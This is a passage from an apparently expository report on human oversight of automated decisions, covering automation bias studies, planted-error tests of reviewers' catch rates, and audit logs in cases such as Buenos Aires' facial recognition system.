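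A later randomised trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, covers 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers working from the records rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool, and the trial found no sign that it harmed patients. Any effect on short-term treatment failure is probably modest. Because failure was rare and Penda's care was already fairly good, the trial could not rule out a small benefit, or a larger one at worse clinics.

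Clinicians in the trial had the authority to overrule the system and often did, usually wrongly in the view of experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. A safeguard can therefore fail because people ignore a good warning, though discussions of human oversight tend to focus on people who trust a machine too much.

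### What it costs to overrule the system

Polish job centres began using an algorithm to categorise unemployed people in 2014, partly to become more efficient, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer. The system gave each entry between 0 and 8 points and used these scores to place the person in one of three profiles, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The profile determined what help the person could apply for.

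*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the system classified about a third of unemployed people as lacking "employment potential", which excluded them from most job programmes. They could not appeal against the profile, so the clerk was their main protection.

Clerks could change a profile they thought was wrong. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, examined the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The override rate, the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change, was just 0.58%. The reasons given were that clerks had too little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective. To remove the fear, managers would have to accept that clerks will sometimes disagree with the system.

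A low override rate can mislead, because an accurate system would also produce one. Here, though, the clerks' own explanations suggest that many profiles went unchallenged for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Researchers studying welfare offices have since paid more attention to such pressures. *How context matters* (2025) observes that earlier work on why staff defer to automated decisions focused on the limits of human thinking. That work offers little guidance to an agency whose clerks can see errors but are afraid to correct them. Poland abandoned the profiling system in 2019.

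Spain gives its police officers a narrower power to override an automated risk level, which they can raise but not lower. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, officers answer a questionnaire, and a system called VioGén estimates the risk that he will attack her again. The risk level affects how much police protection she receives. An external audit published by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases.

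The restriction protects a woman from an officer who doesn't take her seriously. But if her score is too low, her safety still depends on an officer being willing to raise it, even though a higher level commits the police to more work. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This does not show how often low ratings were wrong, because most women with such ratings are not killed. But it is a reason for Spain to find out whether the officers in those 55 cases agreed with the rating or just left it alone.

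An assessor can sit at a reviewer's screen and try both approving and overriding a decision to see how much more work an override takes. If approval takes one click, but disagreement requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature and makes the reviewer miss a target, most busy people will approve. The assessor should also check which evidence officials are allowed to prefer when the system's output conflicts with other evidence. In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, officials reportedly trusted a welfare algorithm over documents that applicants showed them.

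### Who takes the blame

Reviewers also think about what will happen to them if a decision turns out badly. A clerk who wrongly overrules the system has made a personal mistake, while one who agrees with it can say that the computer recommended the decision. This gives clerks a strong reason to agree, although agreeing does not always protect them.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains why in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the equipment had sent the signal to close it. The operators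 thought the valve was shut, made the accident worse, and received much of the blame. The Detroit police chief's response to the false facial recognition match, which Green criticises, follows the same pattern.

Elish's idea suggests a fair test for blaming an operator, which is whether that person had the information, time and power to prevent the harm. It does not excuse every mistake, because operators can be careless. A welfare agency that gives a clerk 2.25 minutes per file and then disciplines that clerk for missing the widow's bill of sale fails the test. Its other clerks will probably learn to protect themselves, perhaps by passing every difficult case to someone else.

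A nominal reviewer can also protect an organisation in court by taking its decisions outside Article 22. Uber tried this defence in the Netherlands when drivers sued it for closing their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a "purely symbolic act", so the decisions could count as solely automated.

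The ruling does not specify how many minutes or what qualifications would have been enough, and courts elsewhere in Europe do not have to follow it. Still, it gives deployers a practical reason to keep evidence of what their reviewers do. An organisation that says a person made the decision may have to prove it, and an employee's name on a form will probably not be enough.

### What an assessor should ask for

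Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer exists but cannot exercise independent judgment. Their article is an argument and does not measure how common this is. The questions below should help an assessor detect it in a particular organisation.

| Question | What to ask for | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Are the reviewers in post? | Payroll records and last month's rota, with names | Vacancies, or reviewers with another full-time job |
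| Do they have time? | Cases per month, hours worked, and the time spent on each case | Most reviews take far less time than experienced staff need |
| Which cases does nobody review? | The written rule for selecting cases, and the results of random checks | The agency checks only cases that the system marks as doubtful |
| Can they recognise an error? | Job requirements, training records, and a few cases for them to work through | Training covers only how to use the software |
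| Can they see other evidence? | A demonstration on a reviewer's own account | The screen shows the score but not the application |
| Can they change the result? | The written delegation of authority, and recent overrides traced to the final payment or action | A supervisor routinely reverses the changes |
| What does disagreement cost them? | Performance targets, and the steps needed to approve and to overrule | Reviewers lose pay or miss targets when they overrule the system |
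| Who takes the blame? | Contracts, disciplinary records, and reports on past failures | Reports name the reviewer but not the people who chose the system or set the workload |
| Who checks the system after an update? | The software's version history, and the local test results for each version | Nobody has tested the current version on local cases |

Where possible, the assessor should choose the cases and interview reviewers without their managers present. A clerk who is afraid to overrule the computer because of a supervisor is unlikely to admit it in front of that supervisor. The assessor should also speak to someone who recently left the job, and ask about the last case in which a reviewer wanted to change a result and could not.

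## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Reviewers who have enough time and the authority to overrule a system may still approve its mistakes. The most direct test is to give them some cases that the system got wrong, without telling them which, and measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they correct. The override rate is easier to obtain because it includes every change reviewers make, so nobody has to know which outputs were wrong.

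In an invented example, two offices each review 1,000 outputs. An assessor has planted errors in 50 of them, and the other 950 are correct.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Planted errors corrected | 20 | 2 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 4% |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 20 | 38 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 50 | 86 |

Reviewers in both offices override the system at the same rate, but Office A catches ten times as many errors. Even so, Office A's reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove, and Office B's introduce more than they remove. An assessor therefore also needs the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, which is about 2% in Office A and 4% in Office B. The catch rate alone can mislead, because an office could catch every error by reversing every recommendation.

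The override rate limits how high the catch rate can be. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change only 1% of all outputs, they can't have corrected more than a fifth of the errors. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of how often the system is wrong, and without one even the Polish clerks' 0.58% is hard to interpret. Frequent agreement alone can't establish automation bias, though it may have been present in the case the EDPS calls a classic example, where police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending.

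### How automation bias works

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, like a clerk who signs the widow's refusal because the system recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study of oncologists who read mammograms with computer prompts. Many failed to act on irregularities that the computer had missed, and some took the lack of a prompt as reassurance when an image was ambiguous.

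A system's usual accuracy makes this worse. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases a week and the system gets one wrong. Even a perfect reviewer would find no errors in the other 199, and after a few months, skipping a check would seem harmless. Bauer similarly argues that the ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good.

According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks, time limits and trust in the system all make automation bias more likely. But in the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred about 7% of the time, and time pressure did not make it measurably more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. Time pressure did seem to make the mistakes more severe, because participants stayed closer to the system's wrong output.

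Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Linda Skitka and colleagues helped establish the subject with experiments in the late 1990s. *Black Box Warning* recounts their argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained both automation bias and complacency in terms of attention.

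In the best-known medical experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers missed more than half of the system's errors. The researchers had invented the suggestions, though, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably soon lose its users' trust.

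### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether training protects doctors from AI errors. The 44 participating physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

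Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. That group's averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 28 points.

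The trial shows that bad AI advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among trained doctors. Every participant had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors given bad advice would have done better without it. Part of the gap may come from not having correct advice rather than from being misled.

A study of knee scans measured how often AI misled clinicians and how often it corrected them. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each looked for a torn ligament in the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, at least 14 days apart and in random order. The researchers could therefore identify each time a clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing a mistaken AI diagnosis. This happened 132 times in 8,000 readings, while the AI corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made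 with AI assistance, so Bauer cites the study as an example of the failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes that remained when clinicians used AI, which were far fewer than without it. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, while the AI alone was right about 91% of the time. In the study's breakdown of outcomes, clinicians still reached the right answer in about two-thirds of the cases the AI got wrong. This is a fairly good result for a safeguard, though the clinicians had only one question to answer about each scan and no patients to deal with.

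The clinicians were poor judges of their own bias. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. An assessor shouldn't rely on reviewers' own accounts of how often a system misleads them.

Studies can also make automation bias look rare by dividing by the wrong total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counts 12 harmful adoptions of a wrong AI prediction in 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate was 10% among the readings where a harmful adoption was possible.

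### Ignoring the system, or following it selectively

A much larger experiment, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that people often ignore AI advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

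The researchers randomly gave some professionals no AI, some a "generic" AI that used applicants' gender and nationality, and some a "fair" AI that did not. They explained how the two systems differed and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning had no apparent effect, since the professionals were equally likely to follow either system, though they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

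Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. But people can ignore much of a system's advice and still be influenced enough by it to discriminate, so a high override rate here would not have shown that the professionals were correcting the system's bias.

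Reviewers may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who ran experiments on public-sector decisions, use the term "selective adherence" for a tendency to follow an algorithm when its prediction matches a stereotype. Selten and colleagues (2023) reported that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. A clerk who already suspects that applicants hide their vehicles may accept the widow's motorcycle without checking it, yet question a score in her favour. The Joint Research Centre's results only partly fit this pattern, because the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

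Selective adherence would make an average catch rate misleading. Suppose two groups suffer equal numbers of errors. An office that catches 70% of the errors against one group and 10% of those against the other has an average catch rate of 40%, the same as Office A. Assessors should plant errors for and against different kinds of applicants and report the results separately.

Experts may be especially likely to disregard an algorithm's advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Penda's clinicians also often rejected valid alerts. A good test therefore includes correct but surprising recommendations, to see whether reviewers reject them.

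### Planting known errors

An assessor can run such a test in an ordinary office:

1. Collect errors that the system has really made, from appeals, complaints and random checks.
2. Ask experienced staff to agree on the right answer to each case without seeing the AI's output.
3. Mix the errors into normal work, spread across reviewers, days and types of applicant.
4. Intercept each planted case before the decision takes effect, and record what the reviewer did, how long it took and which documents the reviewer opened.
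5. Count the planted errors that reviewers corrected and the correct outputs that they wrongly changed.

The test errors should be realistically hard to spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers changed 30% of an AI system's mammogram ratings by one category, making them plausible but wrong, without telling the six radiologists. A welfare agency could test its reviewers with an outdated vehicle entry or income that belongs to someone with a similar name.

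A test with 50 planted errors gives only a rough estimate. Office A's catch rate of 40% has a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%, and Office B's rate of 4% has an interval of about 1% to 13%. The offices clearly differ, but Office A might catch anywhere from just over a quarter to just over half of its errors. Halving the width of the interval would take about 200 planted errors. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, which they may not be if catch rates vary between reviewers. For example, if five reviewers receive ten errors each, one might correct all ten while the other four correct only ten between them. The office's usual catch rate would then be less certain than the interval suggests, because it would depend on who is working.

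Planting too many errors can make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they normally are. If the system is normally wrong in 1% of cases and the test raises this to 6%, reviewers may notice and become more careful. But planting 50 errors at a rate of 1% requires 5,000 cases, which would take the five reviewers in the earlier example about two months at 15 minutes per case.

Real work will also contain errors that nobody planted. The assessor can still calculate the catch rate for the planted errors, but should not assume that every other override was a mistake. Experienced staff need to recheck a sample of the overrides and some of the approvals.

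A low catch rate can have several causes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that error detection depends on whether people can detect the errors at all, whether the particular overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The assessor can distinguish some of these causes by giving the same cases to similar reviewers without the AI's recommendation. If reviewers find 80% of the errors without the recommendation and 40% with it, the recommendation is misleading them. If they find 40% either way, they probably need better evidence or more skill. For example, a clerk whose screen omits the widow's bill of sale needs to see that document, and being more alert would not help.

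Reviewers who see only the cases that the system flags can't catch the ones it wrongly clears, so the assessor also has to plant some errors among the cleared cases and make sure that somebody reviews a sample of those cases.

An office with a result like Office B's should stop describing its decisions as human-reviewed. The EDPS recommends that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer presume the system is acting on its own and put effective oversight in place.

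### Protecting the people whose cases are used

Planting an error in a live application could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The safest method is to use closed cases with known answers or fictional ones, as the Pakistani trial did. Nobody's benefit then depends on the result, but reviewers may recognise an old file from its dates or behave differently if they guess that an applicant is fictional.

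If the agency needs to test live work, it should change only the recommendation that the reviewer sees and leave the applicant's actual record alone. Some further safeguards seem essential:

- A named person outside the review team holds the list of planted errors and can stop the test at any time.
- The software blocks letters and payments for planted cases until that person has restored the correct recommendation. The agency tries this out on fictional cases first.
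- The test excludes urgent cases, such as hospital treatment or protection from violence, where even a short delay could be dangerous.
- The agency's lawyers and data protection staff approve the use of personal data.
- A separate record identifies every planted output, so that it does not distort the agency's statistics or end up in the data used to train the next version of the system.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when or in which files. Knowing this may make them more careful, so planting a few errors throughout the year is better than announcing a test week. A permanent programme might also reduce automation bias, because reviewers would find errors more often, but this needs testing.

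Managers should not use the results to punish individuals. Ten planted errors are too few to rank clerks, and clerks who fear punishment may override more outputs to be safe. A low score is more useful as a reason to look at the workload, the screen and the training.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that various measures can reduce automation bias but none can reliably remove it. Some popular measures have little evidence behind them.

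Reviewers could record their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This suggests that judging first keeps the benefits of AI, but it is weaker evidence that judging first helps people catch errors. The main drawback is that reviewers have to do the whole job before seeing the recommendation. An agency could require this for a random tenth of cases, which would also show how often reviewers abandon a correct answer. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 6% of cases.

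Training did not solve the problem in either study. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. The knee study's clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand and were told not to rely on it completely. Neither study included an untrained group, so training may still have reduced the problem.

**Showing uncertainty.** The knee study also displayed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis and used colour as a warning. The AI still misled people most often where the confidence shown was only 25%. Again, the study had no group without the display, so the display may have prevented some mistakes. It would not help the widow, because the system treats its register as correct and an error there would not lower the confidence shown.

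An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a comparison of two kinds of explanation, in which physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong was 23.6% with one kind and 26.1% with the other.

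Citations can also make reviewers more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI help raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI cited a source that seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted its correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But physicians who had been right resisted its wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The citations may not explain the whole effect, since answers with supporting sources may have been more persuasive in other ways too. A link to the evidence is still useful if reviewers open it and check whether it proves the point.

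**Withholding weak recommendations.** Software can hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead, and leave the person to decide alone. The knee study's researchers simulated this by removing the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that clinicians would be misled 41.7% less often and would lose only 3.2% of the AI's helpful corrections. But total mistakes would fall by just 8.6%, and the real gain could be smaller because the researchers used the same readings to choose which diagnoses to hide and to estimate the benefit. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar approach for predictions that may be less accurate for some groups of patients. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found an increase in false negatives. That would be a poor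 trade-off in tuberculosis screening, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. How reviewers are held accountable probably matters a great deal. Polish clerks who feared their supervisors had a reason to agree with the computer, so an agency should ask reviewers to justify some of their approvals as well as their overrides. It can also check whether they looked at the evidence. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* found, in an experiment on choosing job applicants, that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

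An agency with little money could start by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and asking reviewers to justify some approvals, since neither needs a new AI model. It should then repeat the planted-error test to see whether the catch rate has improved. It could also try giving reviewers feedback. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

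### From the laboratory to an overloaded office

Reviewers' catch rates in the laboratory could be higher or lower than in a real office. Experiments often include many errors (30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, for example), which can make participants suspicious. Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But participants' mistakes cannot hurt a patient, and reviewers responsible for a real person may check more carefully.

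Evidence from real clinics is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients received unnecessary drugs. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did little copying, but it does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

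The larger gap is that most of these experiments tested doctors, who can often check the AI against an image or a patient's symptoms, while a benefits clerk may have only a form and a score. None tested welfare clerks who had 2.25 minutes per file, month after month, and a supervisor who discouraged overrides. The Pakistani trial and the work at Penda come from lower-income countries, but both concern medicine. Very little comparable evidence shows how often reviewers catch errors in those countries' welfare offices, police stations and tribunals. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight in general.

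A local test is therefore more useful than another office's result, and it can be small. Two clerks could split 80 closed files, 20 with known errors and 60 correct, and finish in about ten hours each at 15 minutes per file. If they catch none of the 20 errors, their true catch rate is probably below 17%. That result would be enough for an official to conclude that the office's review is failing to protect applicants from the kind of errors tested.

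## Finding out who reads the audit logs

Planted errors show how reviewers perform during a test. An audit log can show what happened the rest of the time, but it helps only if somebody reads it and can act on what they find.

### What a useful log records

The table gives an invented log entry for the widow's refusal.

| What the log records | Entry | What a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
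| Input | One motorcycle, from a vehicle register two years old | Which other refusals rest on the same register |
| Output | Estimated income above the limit; refuse | How often the system recommends refusal |
| Model version | Version 3, installed in March | Whether refusals rose after an update |
| User | A named clerk's own login | Whom to ask about the decision |
| Reason for the query | New application, with its file number | Whether staff look people up without a case |
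| Human action | Approved after 20 seconds, application not opened | Whether anybody reviewed the case |

Even this entry does not show that she sold the motorcycle, because the log records what the system read, whether or not it was true. It also contains nothing about people the system never considered, such as poor families who did not apply. An auditor has to look for them elsewhere, for instance by surveying a few villages and comparing the results with the list of applicants.

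To be useful, an audit log must record all activity, including that of administrators and test accounts, and nobody should be able to alter it unnoticed. Someone other than the people it might embarrass must have access to it and know enough about the system to recognise unusual activity, since 10,000 queries a day may be normal for one system and alarming for another. Somebody must then act on what the reader finds.

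### Buenos Aires and its list of fugitives

Buenos Aires switched on a facial recognition system in April 2019. Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, then head of the city government, presented it as a tool only for finding fugitives (Abel 2026, *Controles al reconocimiento facial*). The software compared faces on up to 300 cameras at a time with photographs of people wanted by the courts. The names came from CONARC, a national list that then held about 35,000 people, and the photographs came from RENAPER, the national identity registry. The city's rules allowed it to load data only on people who were on that list or named in a court order.

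The list itself contained mistakes. The city's Ombudsman recorded that police stopped a man in the metro over somebody else's armed robbery case from 2002. They held him for more than three hours, and more than two months later the list still showed him as wanted.

In 2020 a digital rights group, ODIA, sued the city, and the human rights organisation CELS later joined the case. The judge, Roberto Andrés Gallardo, visited the police monitoring centre in November 2021. The city's security minister told him that the system had been off since April 2020 because people were wearing masks during the pandemic. The minister also said that loading people into the system was automatic, with "no discretion". Another official said that nobody could enter an identity number by hand to obtain a photograph.

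Gallardo checked these statements against records the city did not control. He asked the national justice ministry for the list of wanted people and RENAPER for its record of the city's requests. The city had requested data 9.9 million times between April 2019 and March 2022, although the list never held more than about 46,000 people. The requests up to December 2021 covered about 7.1 million different identity numbers, more than twice the city's population. Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), a file by federal prosecutors, reproduces some of the judge's counts, including 226 requests about the country's vice-president, 76 about its president and 32 about Javier Milei, then a member of Congress, as well as others about judges and journalists.

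Some of these requests may have been legitimate. RENAPER's agreement with the city also covered identity checks in criminal investigations, and 92 requests concerned a city police officer who had disappeared, whom the police had good reason to look for. But RENAPER's record did not give the purpose of each request. If it had included a reason and a case number, the judge could have separated the legitimate requests from the rest.

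### What the examination found

In April 2022 Gallardo suspended the system and ordered the Airport Security Police, a national force, to seize its data and examine it. The trial ruling, *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino* (2022), sets out the results:

- The file used to update the system contained 7,414 identity numbers that were not on the lists the court had received, and the table of people to search for contained 8,045.
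- Some accounts had names such as "Admin" and "Testing" and could not be linked to a real person. Seventeen accounts had administrator rights.
- Somebody had permanently deleted 356 people's records by hand. The examiners noticed because the serial numbers had gaps.
- The police had used the system continuously until 22 March 2020 and then occasionally until 12 December, months after it was supposedly off.

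The court added the first two figures and concluded that the city had loaded 15,459 people without legal grounds. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes this as queries on more than 15,000 people, but the figure counts stored records. The same person may appear in both the file and the table, so the true number of people could be as low as 8,045. Some of them may have been on the list only between the dates of the court's copies. Still, 8,045 is about a fifth of the 40,689 people in the search table, which is hard to reconcile with an automatic process that loaded only fugitives.

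The examiners could not find out who had loaded these people into the system or why, because its records were too poor. The court therefore had strong evidence that the city had broken the rules, but little to help it identify those responsible.

### The rulings and the system's present status

In July 2022 the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case at the city government's request and upheld the government's appeal against his suspension order, as reported in La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). According to the prosecutors' file, the court did not dispute his findings in that decision.

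His replacement, Elena Liberatori, ruled in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, because it had not put the legally required protections in place. She annulled everything the ministry had used the system to do without a verifiable court order, and ruled that the city could restart it only if the oversight bodies were working. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* points out that she did not strike down the law behind the system, so the city could use the system again if it met her conditions.

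The city appealed and lost in April 2023. The appeals court added that somebody must first test whether the software affects some groups differently, and that the city must tell residents about the system through neighbourhood security forums. In February 2024 a court kept the system off because there was still no agreement on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

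Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the system remains suspended, though the city has invested heavily in more cameras. Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025) reports that similar systems are advancing in several provinces, which the ruling does not bind.

### What would have stayed hidden

Even without the examination, the public would have known that the system led police to stop the wrong people, because the Ombudsman had documented cases and CELS had cited a city document recording 141 false positives. But the public would probably not have learned that people were loaded into the system without grounds, that records were deleted, or that the system was used after its supposed shutdown.

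A special committee of the city's legislature was supposed to monitor the system, but by November 2021 the legislature had still not formed it. The Ombudsman did not receive the information it needed for an audit, and the security ministry's internal auditor had played no part. The city pointed to an audit by a university, but it had signed the agreement for it two years after the launch and gave the court no final report.

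RENAPER had the most revealing record all along. It had received nearly 10,000 requests a day on average, but the total became known only because a judge asked for it. The judge was also lucky that RENAPER belonged to a national government run by the city leadership's political opponents, which had little reason to protect the city. Other places can't count on a similar examination. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, and this case is one of them.

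### Rajasthan: records that managers excused

Reading the records regularly is not enough either. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, 2008) reports a trial that showed this with government nurses in Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan. An earlier survey there had found 45% of medical staff absent from the smallest public health centres.

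The researchers randomly chose some centres for monitoring and compared them with others. On monitored days, the nurses had to stamp a register three times with a machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir, a local charity, collected the records and passed them to the district health administration. The administration had agreed to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of their monitored days in a month, and to suspend those who did so again.

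This worked at first. In the early months, nurses were present on about 60% of monitored days, roughly twice the rate at the comparison centres. Then the local health administration began to accept more and more "exempt days", on which a nurse was officially excused, for instance to attend a meeting. An exempt day did not count as an absence, so the nurse lost no pay. Eighteen months after the start, the scheme no longer had any effect.

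Some exemptions were probably genuine, because nurses do have meetings and home visits. But the records could deter absence only while the administration was willing to punish it, and the officials who granted exemptions apparently were not. A manager could undermine an AI log in the same way, by marking improper searches as "testing" or closing every alert as "reviewed". The log should record each exemption, who approved it and on what evidence. A sudden rise in exemptions is a reason to investigate.

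### Choosing a design, and what it costs

The Buenos Aires case depended on a record that the city could not edit. An agency can create such a record by sending each log entry to an outside body, such as an audit office or a court registry, as soon as the system generates it. If the agency sends the log only once a month, it has up to a month to alter entries first. The outside body needs staff to read the log, and a second copy gives hackers another target.

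Serial numbers revealed the deletions in Buenos Aires, but an administrator who renumbered the remaining records might have hidden them. A stronger method gives each entry a "hash", a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An administrator could still recalculate the whole chain, so the agency should lodge the latest hash with an outsider every day. This costs little, but the chain cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. The chain also makes it harder to delete personal data lawfully, so names and photographs should be stored separately.

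A log also has to be kept until somebody with the power to demand it does so. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been too short in Buenos Aires. If RENAPER had kept only six months of records, its answer in March 2022 would have contained nothing from 2019 or 2020, when the police were using the system. The main drawback of keeping records longer is the risk that somebody steals or misuses them. Storage is a smaller concern, since ten million short text entries fit on a memory stick. An agency can reduce the risk by quickly deleting images of passers-by who matched nobody, while keeping the record of who searched for whom for several years.

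**Published totals** take the least work, but the choice of totals matters. The 9.9 million requests could have had an innocent explanation, because refreshing the photographs on a list of 40,000 every day would produce even more. But a list of that size could not account for 7.1 million different people. A city should publish the number of people searched for, the number on the authorised list, and the numbers of alerts, stops and mistaken stops. Totals don't help individuals find out whether they were affected, and an agency can publish false ones unless somebody checks them against the log.

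If affected people had access to the logs, each could see which office looked them up, when and why. With millions of people checking, someone might notice a search that no auditor would have picked out. But a fugitive could learn that the police were close, so the agency would have to delay some disclosures, and somebody independent should approve each delay. The agency would also need staff to verify identities and answer questions. People who can't read or have no internet access would benefit least unless they could ask in person.

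### When the state is the threat

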